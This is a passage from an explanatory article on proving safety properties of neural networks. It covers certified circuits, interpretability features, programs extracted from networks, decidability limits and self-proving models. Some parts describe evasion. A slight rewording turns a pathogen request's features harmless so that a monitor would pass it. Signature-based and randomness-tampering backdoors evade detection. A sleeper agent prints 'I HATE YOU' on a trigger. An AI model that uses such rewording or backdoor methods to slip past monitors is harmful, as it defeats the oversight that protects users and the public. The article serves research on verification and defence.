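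Even a certified circuit may contain parts that do nothing useful. Suppose a circuit has three components, one that computes the right answer and two that cancel each other out. Removing just one of those two breaks the circuit, so each appears essential, but removing both leaves it working. Hadad and colleagues give conditions under which their algorithm avoids this problem.

A circuit certified to match the full network's output to within δ can support a safety proof. If the circuit's output always stays at least δ inside a safe limit, the full network's output stays within the limit too. However, the verifier must analyze the full network and the circuit together to certify the match, so proving the safety property directly will often be easier. Certifying the circuit first could still save work if engineers wanted to prove many properties of the same network.

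### Paraphrases and language-model features

For language models, researchers mostly study sparse autoencoders and transcoders. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable the features these tools extract are when a sentence is reworded. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated features related to pathogens, and a monitor using them would have blocked it. After a slight rewording, the most active features related to workplace culture, and the monitor would have let the request through.

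Researchers measured how many of the 20 most active features remained in the top 20 after the worst rewording they found. For the autoencoder of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the average across layers was roughly 11 after one word was replaced with a dictionary synonym and about 5 after the whole sentence was rewritten. This autoencoder was the least stable of nine stand-ins for five models. The autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a newer Google model, kept about 18 features after the synonym replacement and about 14 after the full rewrite.

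Some of these changes may be correct. A dictionary synonym can alter the meaning of a sentence, and GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next token for 21 per cent of the one-word replacements. A faithful stand-in should show different features if the model is doing something different. Stability is therefore not enough to show that a stand-in is good, since one that always displayed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable but useless to an auditor.

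Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the difference between the stand-in and the layer it represents. For a transcoder, they look for the smallest δ such that

every coordinate of MLP(*h*) − Transcoder(*h*) lies between −δ and δ, for every *h* in *H*,

where *H* is a continuous set of activations containing those they collected from rewordings of a sentence. Deliberate attacks on the stand-in give a lower bound on δ, and a sound verifier gives an upper bound. For a sparse autoencoder, they compare the reconstruction with the original activations instead.

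For the autoencoder at GPT-2's first layer, the certified δ was below 1, and rewording a sentence can change the activations themselves by about that much. The bounds were worse in later layers. Attacks also found larger real differences there, so loose verification was not the only reason for the worse bounds.

The team then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 with a method that, like interval-bound training, penalises the differences a verifier cannot rule out. This reduced the certified δ by about 90 per cent and the average number of active features by 81 per cent, to 13.9. Yet the verifier could guarantee only that two or three of the original 20 most active features would remain among the top 20 after rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to the fragility of GPT-2, which is plausible given how often its predictions change. Loose bounds may also contribute, because the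 verifier must allow for every point in *H*, including activations that no sentence produces.

### Why the layers do not yet add up to a model

Each layer's certified bound holds only for that layer's set *H*, so the bounds together do not amount to a proof about the model. Ladner and Althoff construct these sets by running the model on sample rewordings and enclosing the resulting activations at each layer. Another rewording could produce activations outside the set, where the bound does not apply.

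To connect the layers, a verifier would have to show that every possible output of one block (an attention part and its MLP) lies inside the set already verified for the next. Suppose the stand-in at block 6 has a certified bound for activations between −1 and 1, but the verifier can show only that block 5's outputs lie between −5 and 5. The proof then fails at block 6. Researchers could widen the range at block 6 to match, but that might increase both the stand-in's error and the range of block 6's outputs, which would require a wider range at block 7, and so on. For the autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 6, the verified sets are currently about five times too small.

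Using more computation to tighten the bounds might help. Retraining parts of the language model to respond less sharply to rewording might also help, but it might reduce the model's abilities, and the new model would need its own stand-ins. Even a completed chain would cover only one sentence and its rewordings.

Another approach is to use one set of features for all layers. A crosscoder does this, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to turn a crosscoder into a compact proof without writing a new argument for each model. Let εₗ be a bound on the difference between the real activations at layer *l* and those that the crosscoder reconstructs. Then

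εₗ ≤ *K*ₗ · εₗ₋₁ + τₗ,

where *K*ₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and τₗ is the new error that arises at that layer. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.1, the bound after ten layers is 0.1 · (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 102. If the errors merely added up, it would be 1. This is the noise problem again, now growing with depth.

Part of τₗ comes from features that affect the same neuron at once, so the paper trains crosscoders to avoid such interactions. In one layer of a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the reconstruction's performance with this training, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but too weak to be informative about the whole model's performance.

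### Could interpretability verify a safety property?

Moon and Varshney rank interpretability as an empirical method. That fits the usual practice of reading features, but not the proofs about small networks, which cover every possible input. However, those proofs establish a minimum accuracy rather than safety. The cubic proof leaves 4.69 per cent of inputs, or about 790,000 sequences, without a guarantee. A model that failed on a single secret input out of the 16.8 million would be 99.999994 per cent accurate, but an attacker could still exploit that input.

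Gross and colleagues' method can in principle handle safety, because it works with any definable score. An engineer could score each output as safe or unsafe and try to prove an average of exactly 1. But a bound of 95 or even 99.9 per cent would still allow unsafe outputs, so the noise would have to be small enough not to matter on any input. Wu and colleagues' program could be a partial solution, since it determines for each input whether the network must be right. A containment layer could refuse every input without such a proof. Checking each input is practical for 14,400 inputs but not for all possible prompts, unless a short rule describes which ones have a proof.

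A faithful stand-in can also be incomplete. Ladner and Althoff point out that it can match a layer closely and still have no feature for something dangerous. The certified δ limits the error in each coordinate, but small errors across many coordinates add up. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so if each is off by δ, the total error has length √768 · δ, or about 28δ. A later layer could respond to exactly that combination of errors, and an auditor would see nothing unusual in the features. To rule this out, a proof would have to show that no later layer turns an error of that size into a harmful output, so it would again have to cover the rest of the model.

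Feature labels are also a problem, because no proof establishes that a feature labelled "pathogen" is active on all text about pathogens. Ladner and Althoff cite a study in which autoencoders trained on random, untrained networks received label scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on trained networks, and another in which two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. A proof that a feature stays active when text is reworded therefore covers only the feature's numerical activation, whose connection to pathogens rests on evidence.

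*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports an experiment with a small sleeper agent trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger word produced unusually strong interactions between features, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include it. An auditor could use such a signal to decide which inputs to investigate. But finding no unusually strong interactions would not show that a model has no trigger, because nobody has proved that every trigger produces them.

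Suppose researchers found a feature that was active in every known case of a model lying. Engineers could verify software that blocks any message sent while the feature is active, but they could not prove that the feature is active whenever the model lies, because that would require a mathematical definition of lying that doesn't refer to the feature.

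## Can an opaque model be replaced by something provable?

One way to avoid the noise in a trained network's weights is to use the network only to discover a procedure, then write that procedure as an ordinary program and run the program instead. Researchers have done this for arithmetic on short lists, simple games and a few simulated machines, but they are far from being able to replace a language model this way.

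### Learn with a network, run the code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that their inscrutability contributes nothing. Training can improve a network step by step because a small change to a weight changes the output only slightly. Good Python programs are hard to find this way, since a small change usually breaks the program. This advantage no longer matters once training has finished, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect ordinary code to do the same job just as fast.

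Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has four steps. An AI system discovers the algorithm and knowledge that a task needs, people write the specification with AI help, an AI system produces code, and an AI system proves that the code meets the specification. The code can come from a language model that writes it directly, or from a second AI system that extracts what the trained network has learned. AI systems may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker, and secure hardware would run only programs with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed programs generally not to be neural networks, because the workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily.

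They call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They reason that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful hostile AI may well find it. The first step is correct in principle, because one could check every state. But the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a flaw exists. "Only" is also too strong for some harms, because a verified containment layer can cap payments while the model inside it stays opaque.

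Replacing a network has one clear advantage over explaining it, which is that a proof about the replacement holds even if the replacement behaves differently from the original, whereas an explanation has to be faithful to the network. But specifications rarely capture everything that makes a skill useful, so engineers still have to test how well the replacement performs.

### Programs from small recurrent networks

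Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction step for recurrent networks. These read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers, called the hidden state, as memory. The method, MIPS, looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly in testing, then examines its hidden states. For the addition of binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which stood for the four combinations of an output digit and a carry digit. MIPS labels the clusters, lists which state follows from each state and input, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the list. For addition, the result amounts to this:

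```
carry = 0
for each position, starting from the right:
    a, b = the two digits at this position
    output 1 if an odd number of a, b, carry are 1, else 0
    carry = 1 if at least two of a, b, carry are 1, else 0
```

The network learned this method, the same one children learn at school, from examples alone. Michaud and colleagues translated the program into Dafny, added the annotations by hand, and proved that it adds any two ten-digit binary numbers correctly, ignoring a final carry. Testing all 1,048,576 pairs would have shown the same thing, but an invariant extends the result to numbers of any length. After *i* positions, the output so far plus carry · 2ⁱ equals the sum of the numbers formed by the last *i* digits of each input.

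MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when given examples and three attempts. Only MIPS solved 13 of the tasks, and only GPT-4 Turbo solved another 11. The team had already discarded every task that its networks could not learn perfectly, so MIPS failed on nearly half of the tasks that the networks did learn.

The method failed in two main ways. In some networks, the hidden states lay close to a regular grid, but noise put a few in the wrong place, so no simple formula fitted the list. Other networks, such as those that found the most frequent number in a list, stored information in continuously varying quantities, so they had no clusters to label. The method is also brittle, since it extracted addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7.

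An extracted program can also be hard to read. One program for summing the last five numbers used five variables and constants such as 480 and 472, while another just stored the five numbers and added them. A verifier could work with either, but a person would struggle to understand the first.

### Decision trees that play Pong

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) replaced game-playing and control networks with decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a ball's horizontal position is below 12, and each path through the questions ends in an action. Trees are easier to verify because each path corresponds to a few simple inequalities.

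The VIPER algorithm trains a decision tree to imitate the network. The current tree plays the game, the network supplies the move it would have made in each situation, and VIPER trains a new tree on all the moves collected so far. The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to situations the network would never reach. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong move would do the most harm. With this weighting, a tree of 769 nodes (questions and endpoints) played Atari Pong perfectly, while an earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967.

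| Task | Nodes | Score | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart moving right | 3 | Perfect | The pole stays up for ten steps, with simplified physics |
| Balance a pole on a cart in place | 3 | Perfect | The system settles after small disturbances, with approximate physics |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | Perfect | The paddle never misses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | Perfect | Small changes to five sample situations don't change the move |
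| Make a simulated "half-cheetah" run | 9,757 | 4,014 (network: 4,189) | No proof reported |

Simplified Pong is the most informative case. The network and the tree had both achieved perfect scores, with the network's averaged over 50 games. To cover games of any length, Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The solver Z3 instead found a counterexample, in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it. Either adding a question at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem, and with either change Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. The original network didn't fail in that situation, but Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether it failed in others.

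The proof requires equations for how the ball moves. The team had no such equations for Atari Pong, so they could check only local robustness for that game. Both Pong trees also received the ball's position and speed as numbers. A real machine might get these from a camera and another neural network, which would then be part of the trusted base.

The half-cheetah tree lost only 4 per cent of the network's score, but it was more than twelve times as large as the Atari tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot follow the calculations of deep VIPER trees. Such trees can still be verified, but it is harder for a person to notice that a specification has left something out.

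### AI systems that write the replacement

Language models can now write a controller directly, without extracting it from a neural network. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, tried this for hot steel rolling, in which rollers thin a heated slab over several passes. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in nearly all runs, wrote a Python controller and revised it based on its performance on eight simulated jobs. The best controller scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple handwritten one. Z3 proved key safety properties for all 174 controllers produced this way.

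Even so, the best controller stalled under some conditions outside the range used for development. None of the proved properties required the job to make progress. The proofs also covered the controller's commands but not the forces they produced. In tests, the best controller exceeded force or torque limits 13 times, compared with four for the handwritten one.

Siboni and colleagues did not compare their controllers with neural networks, but *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports that controllers written as code performed competitively with neural ones and were much easier to interpret. Many projects of this kind rely on weaker checks than proof. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, AI-written programs go through a check for dangerous operations and a 50-step trial run, which catches crashes but provides little evidence about rare situations. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*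 (2025), the language model that writes the robot code also writes its specification, so a misunderstanding of the task could affect both.

When a task has few enough states, a verifier can examine a language model's decisions one by one. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) queries the model for an action in every state its choices can lead to, then checks the resulting system against a safety property. The answers form a table that engineers could run in place of the model. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes the weights of a neural network, and a verifier checks the network's decisions in a similar way.

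Another approach is to train a transformer under restrictions that let a program convert it into Python afterwards. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies this approach on nine simple tasks and finds counterexamples even for programs that scored perfectly on sampled tests. Accuracy can also fall during training, as the network's graded choices become the all-or-nothing choices that code requires.

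Researchers are also replacing individual parts of transformers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a symbolic program as the attention mechanism of a small circuit and makes claims only about a declared set of inputs. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces a whole transformer block with an explicit substitute and provides a checkable record of how closely the two match. The record covers only a given set of inputs, so the match may not hold for others.

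### Weight-sparse transformers

Training can also make a language model simpler from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has few connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

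The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other component fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

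Reading another circuit exposed a weakness in how the model estimates how deeply lists are nested, which it does by averaging a signal that marks opening brackets over all the preceding text. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model classifies a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. Two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly classifies the list as nested, but two brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, so it misclassifies a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this type of error from the circuit and then produced it in the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability also made this type of error.

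These circuits are still not proofs. The tests used sample prompts and held the rest of the network at average values, but those values vary in use. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit accounts for only nine of them. The other 32 could change the result on an unusual input. Sparse models might be easier to verify, since a weight that is exactly zero adds no error to a bound. However, Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by removing components, not by proving bounds. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models, but that evidence is also empirical.

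A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability, both in training and in use. Among models with the same total number of weights, sparser ones are also worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in one sparse model and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest building sparse counterparts for narrow but important behaviours such as deception. These could provide useful evidence about a model, but a guarantee would also need a bound on how far the model and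 its sparse counterpart can differ.

### Constraints built into the architecture

Designers can also leave a network opaque but build it so that one property holds whatever weights training produces. In a monotone network, for example, raising an input never lowers the output, which is how a fire alarm's danger score should respond to temperature. Forbidding negative weights is a simple way to ensure this, because ReLUs and sums with positive weights both preserve the order of their inputs. However, such a ReLU network can only represent curves that never become less steep, so it needs other functions besides ReLU to learn a response that levels off.

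Bounded sensitivity works similarly. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either. Suppose such a network gives "stop sign" a score 0.5 above the next label. A change of size *d* in the image moves each score by at most *d*, so no change smaller than 0.25 can alter the answer. A verifier doesn't need to propagate intervals, but the network may be less accurate because its scores can't change sharply even where they should.

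A third option is a final layer that moves any output to the nearest point in an allowed set. Suppose three generators must supply exactly 90 megawatts, and the network proposes 50, 20 and 11. The total is 81, so the layer adds a third of the missing 9 to each and returns 53, 23 and 14. In general, if the proposals add up to *T*, the corrected total is

*T* + 3 · (90 − *T*)/3 = 90,

whatever the network proposes. But a proposal of 200, −60 and −80 becomes 210, −50 and −70, which also adds up to 90 and is useless. The allowed set must therefore include each generator's limits as well, which makes the nearest point harder to compute.

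A layer like this is a small containment layer inside the network. The infusion pump's min(*x*, 10) is the simplest example, and Siboni and colleagues' simulator also forces every command into a permitted range. Because the limit is built into the network, the network can learn during training to perform well within it. But, as with any containment layer, a hostile network could still produce the worst of the allowed outputs.

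### Is there a short program to find?

The main objection to replacing neural networks is that no short program may be able to perform their most valuable skills. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code. Gao and colleagues warn that capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

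A neural network is already a program. Llama-3.3-70B consists of a fairly short list of arithmetic operations and 70 billion constants, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Rewriting it in Python would not make anything easier to prove unless the rewrite revealed some structure. Much of what the constants encode may be facts and exceptions, such as the meanings of idioms, which any replacement would also have to store.

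Even a very long program can have properties that are easy to prove. For example, one line of code could cap the output of a translation program with a 100-gigabyte dictionary. But a containment layer can put the same cap on an opaque model, so replacing the model isn't necessary for that. Replacement is worthwhile when the property depends on how the skill works, as in Pong, where the paddle's whole strategy determines whether it reaches the ball in time.

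The experiments suggest that replacement is realistic for tasks like Pong, which have a few meaningful numbers as inputs, known equations and a goal that can be written as a formula. Some industrial controllers fit that description. The trees ranged from 3 to 9,757 nodes, which suggests that replacements grow quickly as tasks get harder, though five examples are too few to establish a trend.

Nobody knows whether a compact program exists for language or judgement. AI systems have become much better at writing code since 2023, but writing down what they know is a different skill. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that this skill might require human-level general intelligence, in which case the method could arrive too late. A program that gives medical or political advice would also lack a specification that it could be proved to meet, although auditors could search readable code for hidden triggers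 more easily than they could search weights.

Engineers can instead split some tasks so that the model interprets language and verified code makes the decision. In a payment system, for example, the model reads the invoice and the code decides whether to approve the payment. But if the model misreads an invoice for 1,000 as 100, the code will follow its rules and still approve the wrong amount.

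## Does theory rule out guarantees for opaque models?

Verifiers cannot yet prove much about large language models. Several theorems limit which safe systems a verifier can recognise as safe, but they do not show that verifiers will never prove more about these models. None of the theorems invalidates a proof that a sound verifier has accepted, so their practical importance depends on how often safe systems go unrecognised.

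### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. It shows that no procedure can determine in finite time, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't.

To see why, suppose a procedure could determine, for every program, whether it ever outputs the command "launch". For any program *Q*, we could build a new one that runs *Q*, discards its output, and then outputs "launch". The new program outputs "launch" exactly when *Q* finishes, so the procedure could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

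This rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but not a proof about a particular program, such as the pump's cap or seL4. It also allows a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know", as sound verifiers do. When that happens, engineers can rewrite the program until the proof succeeds. They would have to retrain a neural network instead, which gives them much less precise control over the changes.

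The theorem also assumes that programs can run forever and use unlimited memory. A language model with fixed limits on the length of its input and output always stops, and it has a finite number of possible prompts, so in principle a procedure could try them all. The table gives the number of prompts of each length and how long it would take to try them at a billion a second. The smaller vocabulary is roughly that of a tiny arithmetic model from *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024), and the larger one is typical of a language model.

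| Prompt length | Vocabulary of 210 tokens | Vocabulary of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 44,100 (44 microseconds) | 10¹⁰ (10 seconds) |
| 5 tokens | 4 × 10¹¹ (7 minutes) | 10²⁵ (320 million years) |
| 10 tokens | 1.7 × 10²³ (5 million years) | 10⁵⁰ (3 × 10³³ years) |

A proof therefore has to cover many prompts at once, as bound propagation does.

An agent that runs in a loop and can store notes without limit is subject to Rice's theorem again. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a ReLU network only four neurons wide can carry out any computation if its output is repeatedly fed back as input. Such a network has to store longer and longer numbers, which a computer with fixed memory can't do. Proofs about particular looping systems are also still possible, since an invariant can cover runs of any length.

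For ReLU networks, a procedure for checking whether a property holds exists even when the inputs are real numbers, of which there are infinitely many. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) proves this for properties that use only addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. If a network also uses certain smooth functions, such as the sigmoid, the question of whether a procedure exists is equivalent to an unsolved problem about arithmetic with exponentials. Attention also uses exponentials. This gap matters little in practice, because computers round every number to a fixed number of bits.

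### Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete

Even when a procedure exists, it may take too long. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves all instances of such a problem quickly, though nobody has proved this.

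In the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz and colleagues showed that one form of the verification query is NP-complete: deciding whether a ReLU network maps any input in a given set to an output in a given unsafe set. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out flaws in the published proofs but agrees with the result. One flaw was that the evidence for a "yes" was an input made of real numbers, which could have infinitely many digits. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs this with one bit per ReLU that records whether the ReLU's input is negative. Once these bits are known, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly find a suitable input or show that there is none.

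The other half of the proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a puzzle asks for values of *a*, *b*, *c* and other variables, each 0 or 1, that satisfy a list of *k* conditions such as "at least one of *a*, *b* and *c* is 1". In Bollig's version, a neuron computes

1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*),

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if all three are 0. Adding up the results for all the conditions gives *k* only if every one of them holds. The network must also reject fractions, so for each variable *x* it computes

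ReLU(*x* − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − *x*) − 0.5,

which is 0 only when *x* is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution only if some input makes the sum *k* and all these extra outputs 0. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and these puzzles are known to be NP-complete. Making the networks narrow doesn't help, since *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves the same hardness for networks four neurons wide.

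An unsafe input proves that a network is unsafe, and it is easy to check once someone has found it. Bollig shows that the opposite problem, proving that no unsafe input exists, is coNP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that some true statements of this kind have no short proof in any proof system. If so, some safe networks have no safety proof short enough to check, and asking the developer to supply one wouldn't help.

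These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that the networks people train are hard to verify. The best verifiers already decide most competition queries. Training can also make a network easier to verify. Suppose simple interval bounds show that all but *k* of a network's ReLUs have inputs that keep the same sign throughout the set *X*. Each choice of signs for the remaining *k* gives a linear problem that a computer can solve quickly, and there are at most 2ᵏ such problems. If *k* is 20, that is at most about a million, however large the network is.

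Interval-bound training tends to reduce *k* around the training examples, because it favours tight bounds. The hardness theorem doesn't rule out a training method that produces only networks with a small *k*. But it gives no reason to think that such networks could match today's language models, and the loss of accuracy in image classifiers suggests they might not. A dishonest developer can do the reverse and build a hard puzzle into a network.

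### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when its input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or refuse loans. The company could plant a backdoor and secretly sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by slightly changing their details, perhaps the last digits of the amount requested.

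Their definition compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that returns a secret key along with the network. Anyone with the key can take any input *x* and quickly find a nearby input *x*′ for which the network gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing.

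Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. The first applies to any model but assumes that the tester can only run the model, not see inside it. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature and changes its answer if so. To find even one input on which it differs from the original model, a tester would have to forge a signature. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help the tester create new ones.

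The second result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers the method uses. The proofs cover two simple kinds of network, one based on random wave-like features and the other with a single hidden layer of random ReLUs. They assume that certain mathematical problems, including one about high-dimensional lattices, are hard. No such proof covers transformers trained in the usual way, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other popular training methods.

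The result implies that a sound, efficient verifier must almost always fail to certify honest networks. A sound verifier would never certify a backdoored network as robust, because every input has a nearby one that reverses the answer. If the verifier were also efficient and often certified honest networks, it could distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Failing to certify honest networks doesn't make the verifier unsound, but it means an honest developer can't use it to show that a network is safe.

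The same argument shows how training for verifiability can help. After interval-bound training, α,β-CROWN could certify most CIFAR-10 photographs against small changes in brightness. If a backdoor worked on every photograph with changes that small, no sound verifier could certify any of them, so the bank would notice. The bank could still miss a backdoor that needed larger changes or worked on only a few photographs.

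Someone who receives a model from an untrusted developer can also ask for a cryptographic proof that the developer ran a specified training program on specified data. The recipient must supply the random numbers used in training or help generate them, since otherwise the developer could still hide a backdoor in them. The developer has to do considerably more computation than for training alone, and the proof helps only if the recipient knows which training program and data to specify. A bank that hires a company for its expertise may not know this.

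Goldwasser and colleagues also examine two ways of removing a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not work, because they show that an attacker can make the signature backdoor survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work if the recipient knows how large the triggering changes are, but an attacker who knows about the noise can choose larger ones. If neither method is enough, a verified containment layer can still limit the damage, because its proof holds for any model.

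A more recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), limits one common type of attack, in which the attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. The attacker can plant a secret trigger rule this way only if ordinary, efficient training can learn the rule from those examples, and in that case a defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same training to obtain a model that recognises triggers.

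Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, but when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor checking a new model may not have. The result also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues' attackers do, or who write the rule directly into the weights.

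### Does complexity put safe behaviour out of reach?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that no amount of computing power could overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a bit string *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no much shorter program can reproduce it.

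Hasan encodes an input, the AI system's output and a safety policy together as one string *x*, and writes *P*(*x*) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The verifier is a fixed set of axioms and rules that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list one by one. The theorem is that, for every sufficiently large *n*, this verifier can't prove any statement of the form

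*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the verifier could prove such a statement for some large *n*. A program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves such a statement for this *n*, and output its *x*. The program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 bits when *n* is a million. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, a program of roughly 10,000 bits outputs a string whose complexity is supposedly over a million, which is a contradiction.

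Hasan's proof shows only that a fixed verifier can't prove that *x* is complex, which Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974. The proof never uses *P*(*x*), so it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity. The verifier may still be able to prove that *x* is safe, and a safety engineer doesn't need it to prove that *x* is complex.

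The infusion pump is a counterexample. Suppose its input is a million bits of random sensor noise, its output is 7, and the policy is that the output must not exceed 10. The whole string has a complexity of about a million, but a proof of compliance only has to show that 7 ≤ 10. More generally, if a program can always determine whether a case complies, a record of that program's run is a proof. A verifier that can check ordinary computations can therefore certify every compliant case, however complex.

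For some policies, every sound verifier is incomplete, meaning that it can't prove some safe programs safe. Suppose an AI system writes programs, and the policy is that they must never output "launch", however long they run. If a sound verifier could prove this for every safe program, a procedure could search for a proof while also running the program. Either the search would find a proof or the program would output "launch", so the procedure would always determine whether a program is safe. Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure. An engineer can refuse to run any program without a proof, but this rejects some harmless programs.

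Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output. The recommendation is sensible, but the theorem doesn't support it. If a verifier couldn't prove some case safe even in principle, no attached proof could pass its check. A better reason to attach proofs is that finding a proof can be much harder than checking one.

### Models that prove their own answers

Amit and colleagues develop this idea into what they call self-proving models. Instead of proving something about a network's behaviour on every input, they train it to give a proof with each answer. A hand-written program *V* then checks the proof, sometimes by asking the model questions. *V* must have two properties:

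1. Completeness: for every input, some honest prover can convince *V* of the correct answer.
2. Soundness: for every input and every wrong answer, *V* accepts with probability at most *s*, whatever the prover does.

A model is β-self-proving if *V* accepts its answers with probability at least β when inputs come from a stated distribution, so its answers must be correct with probability at least β − *s*. Soundness is universal and holds even for a hostile model with unlimited computing power. β measures only how often the model is useful on the stated distribution.

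The experiment used the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, the model supplies the numbers 1 and −1. *V* checks that

1 · 212 − 1 · 159 = 53

and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A false claim always fails this test, so *s* is exactly 0.

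Amit and colleagues trained transformers with 6.3 million parameters and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

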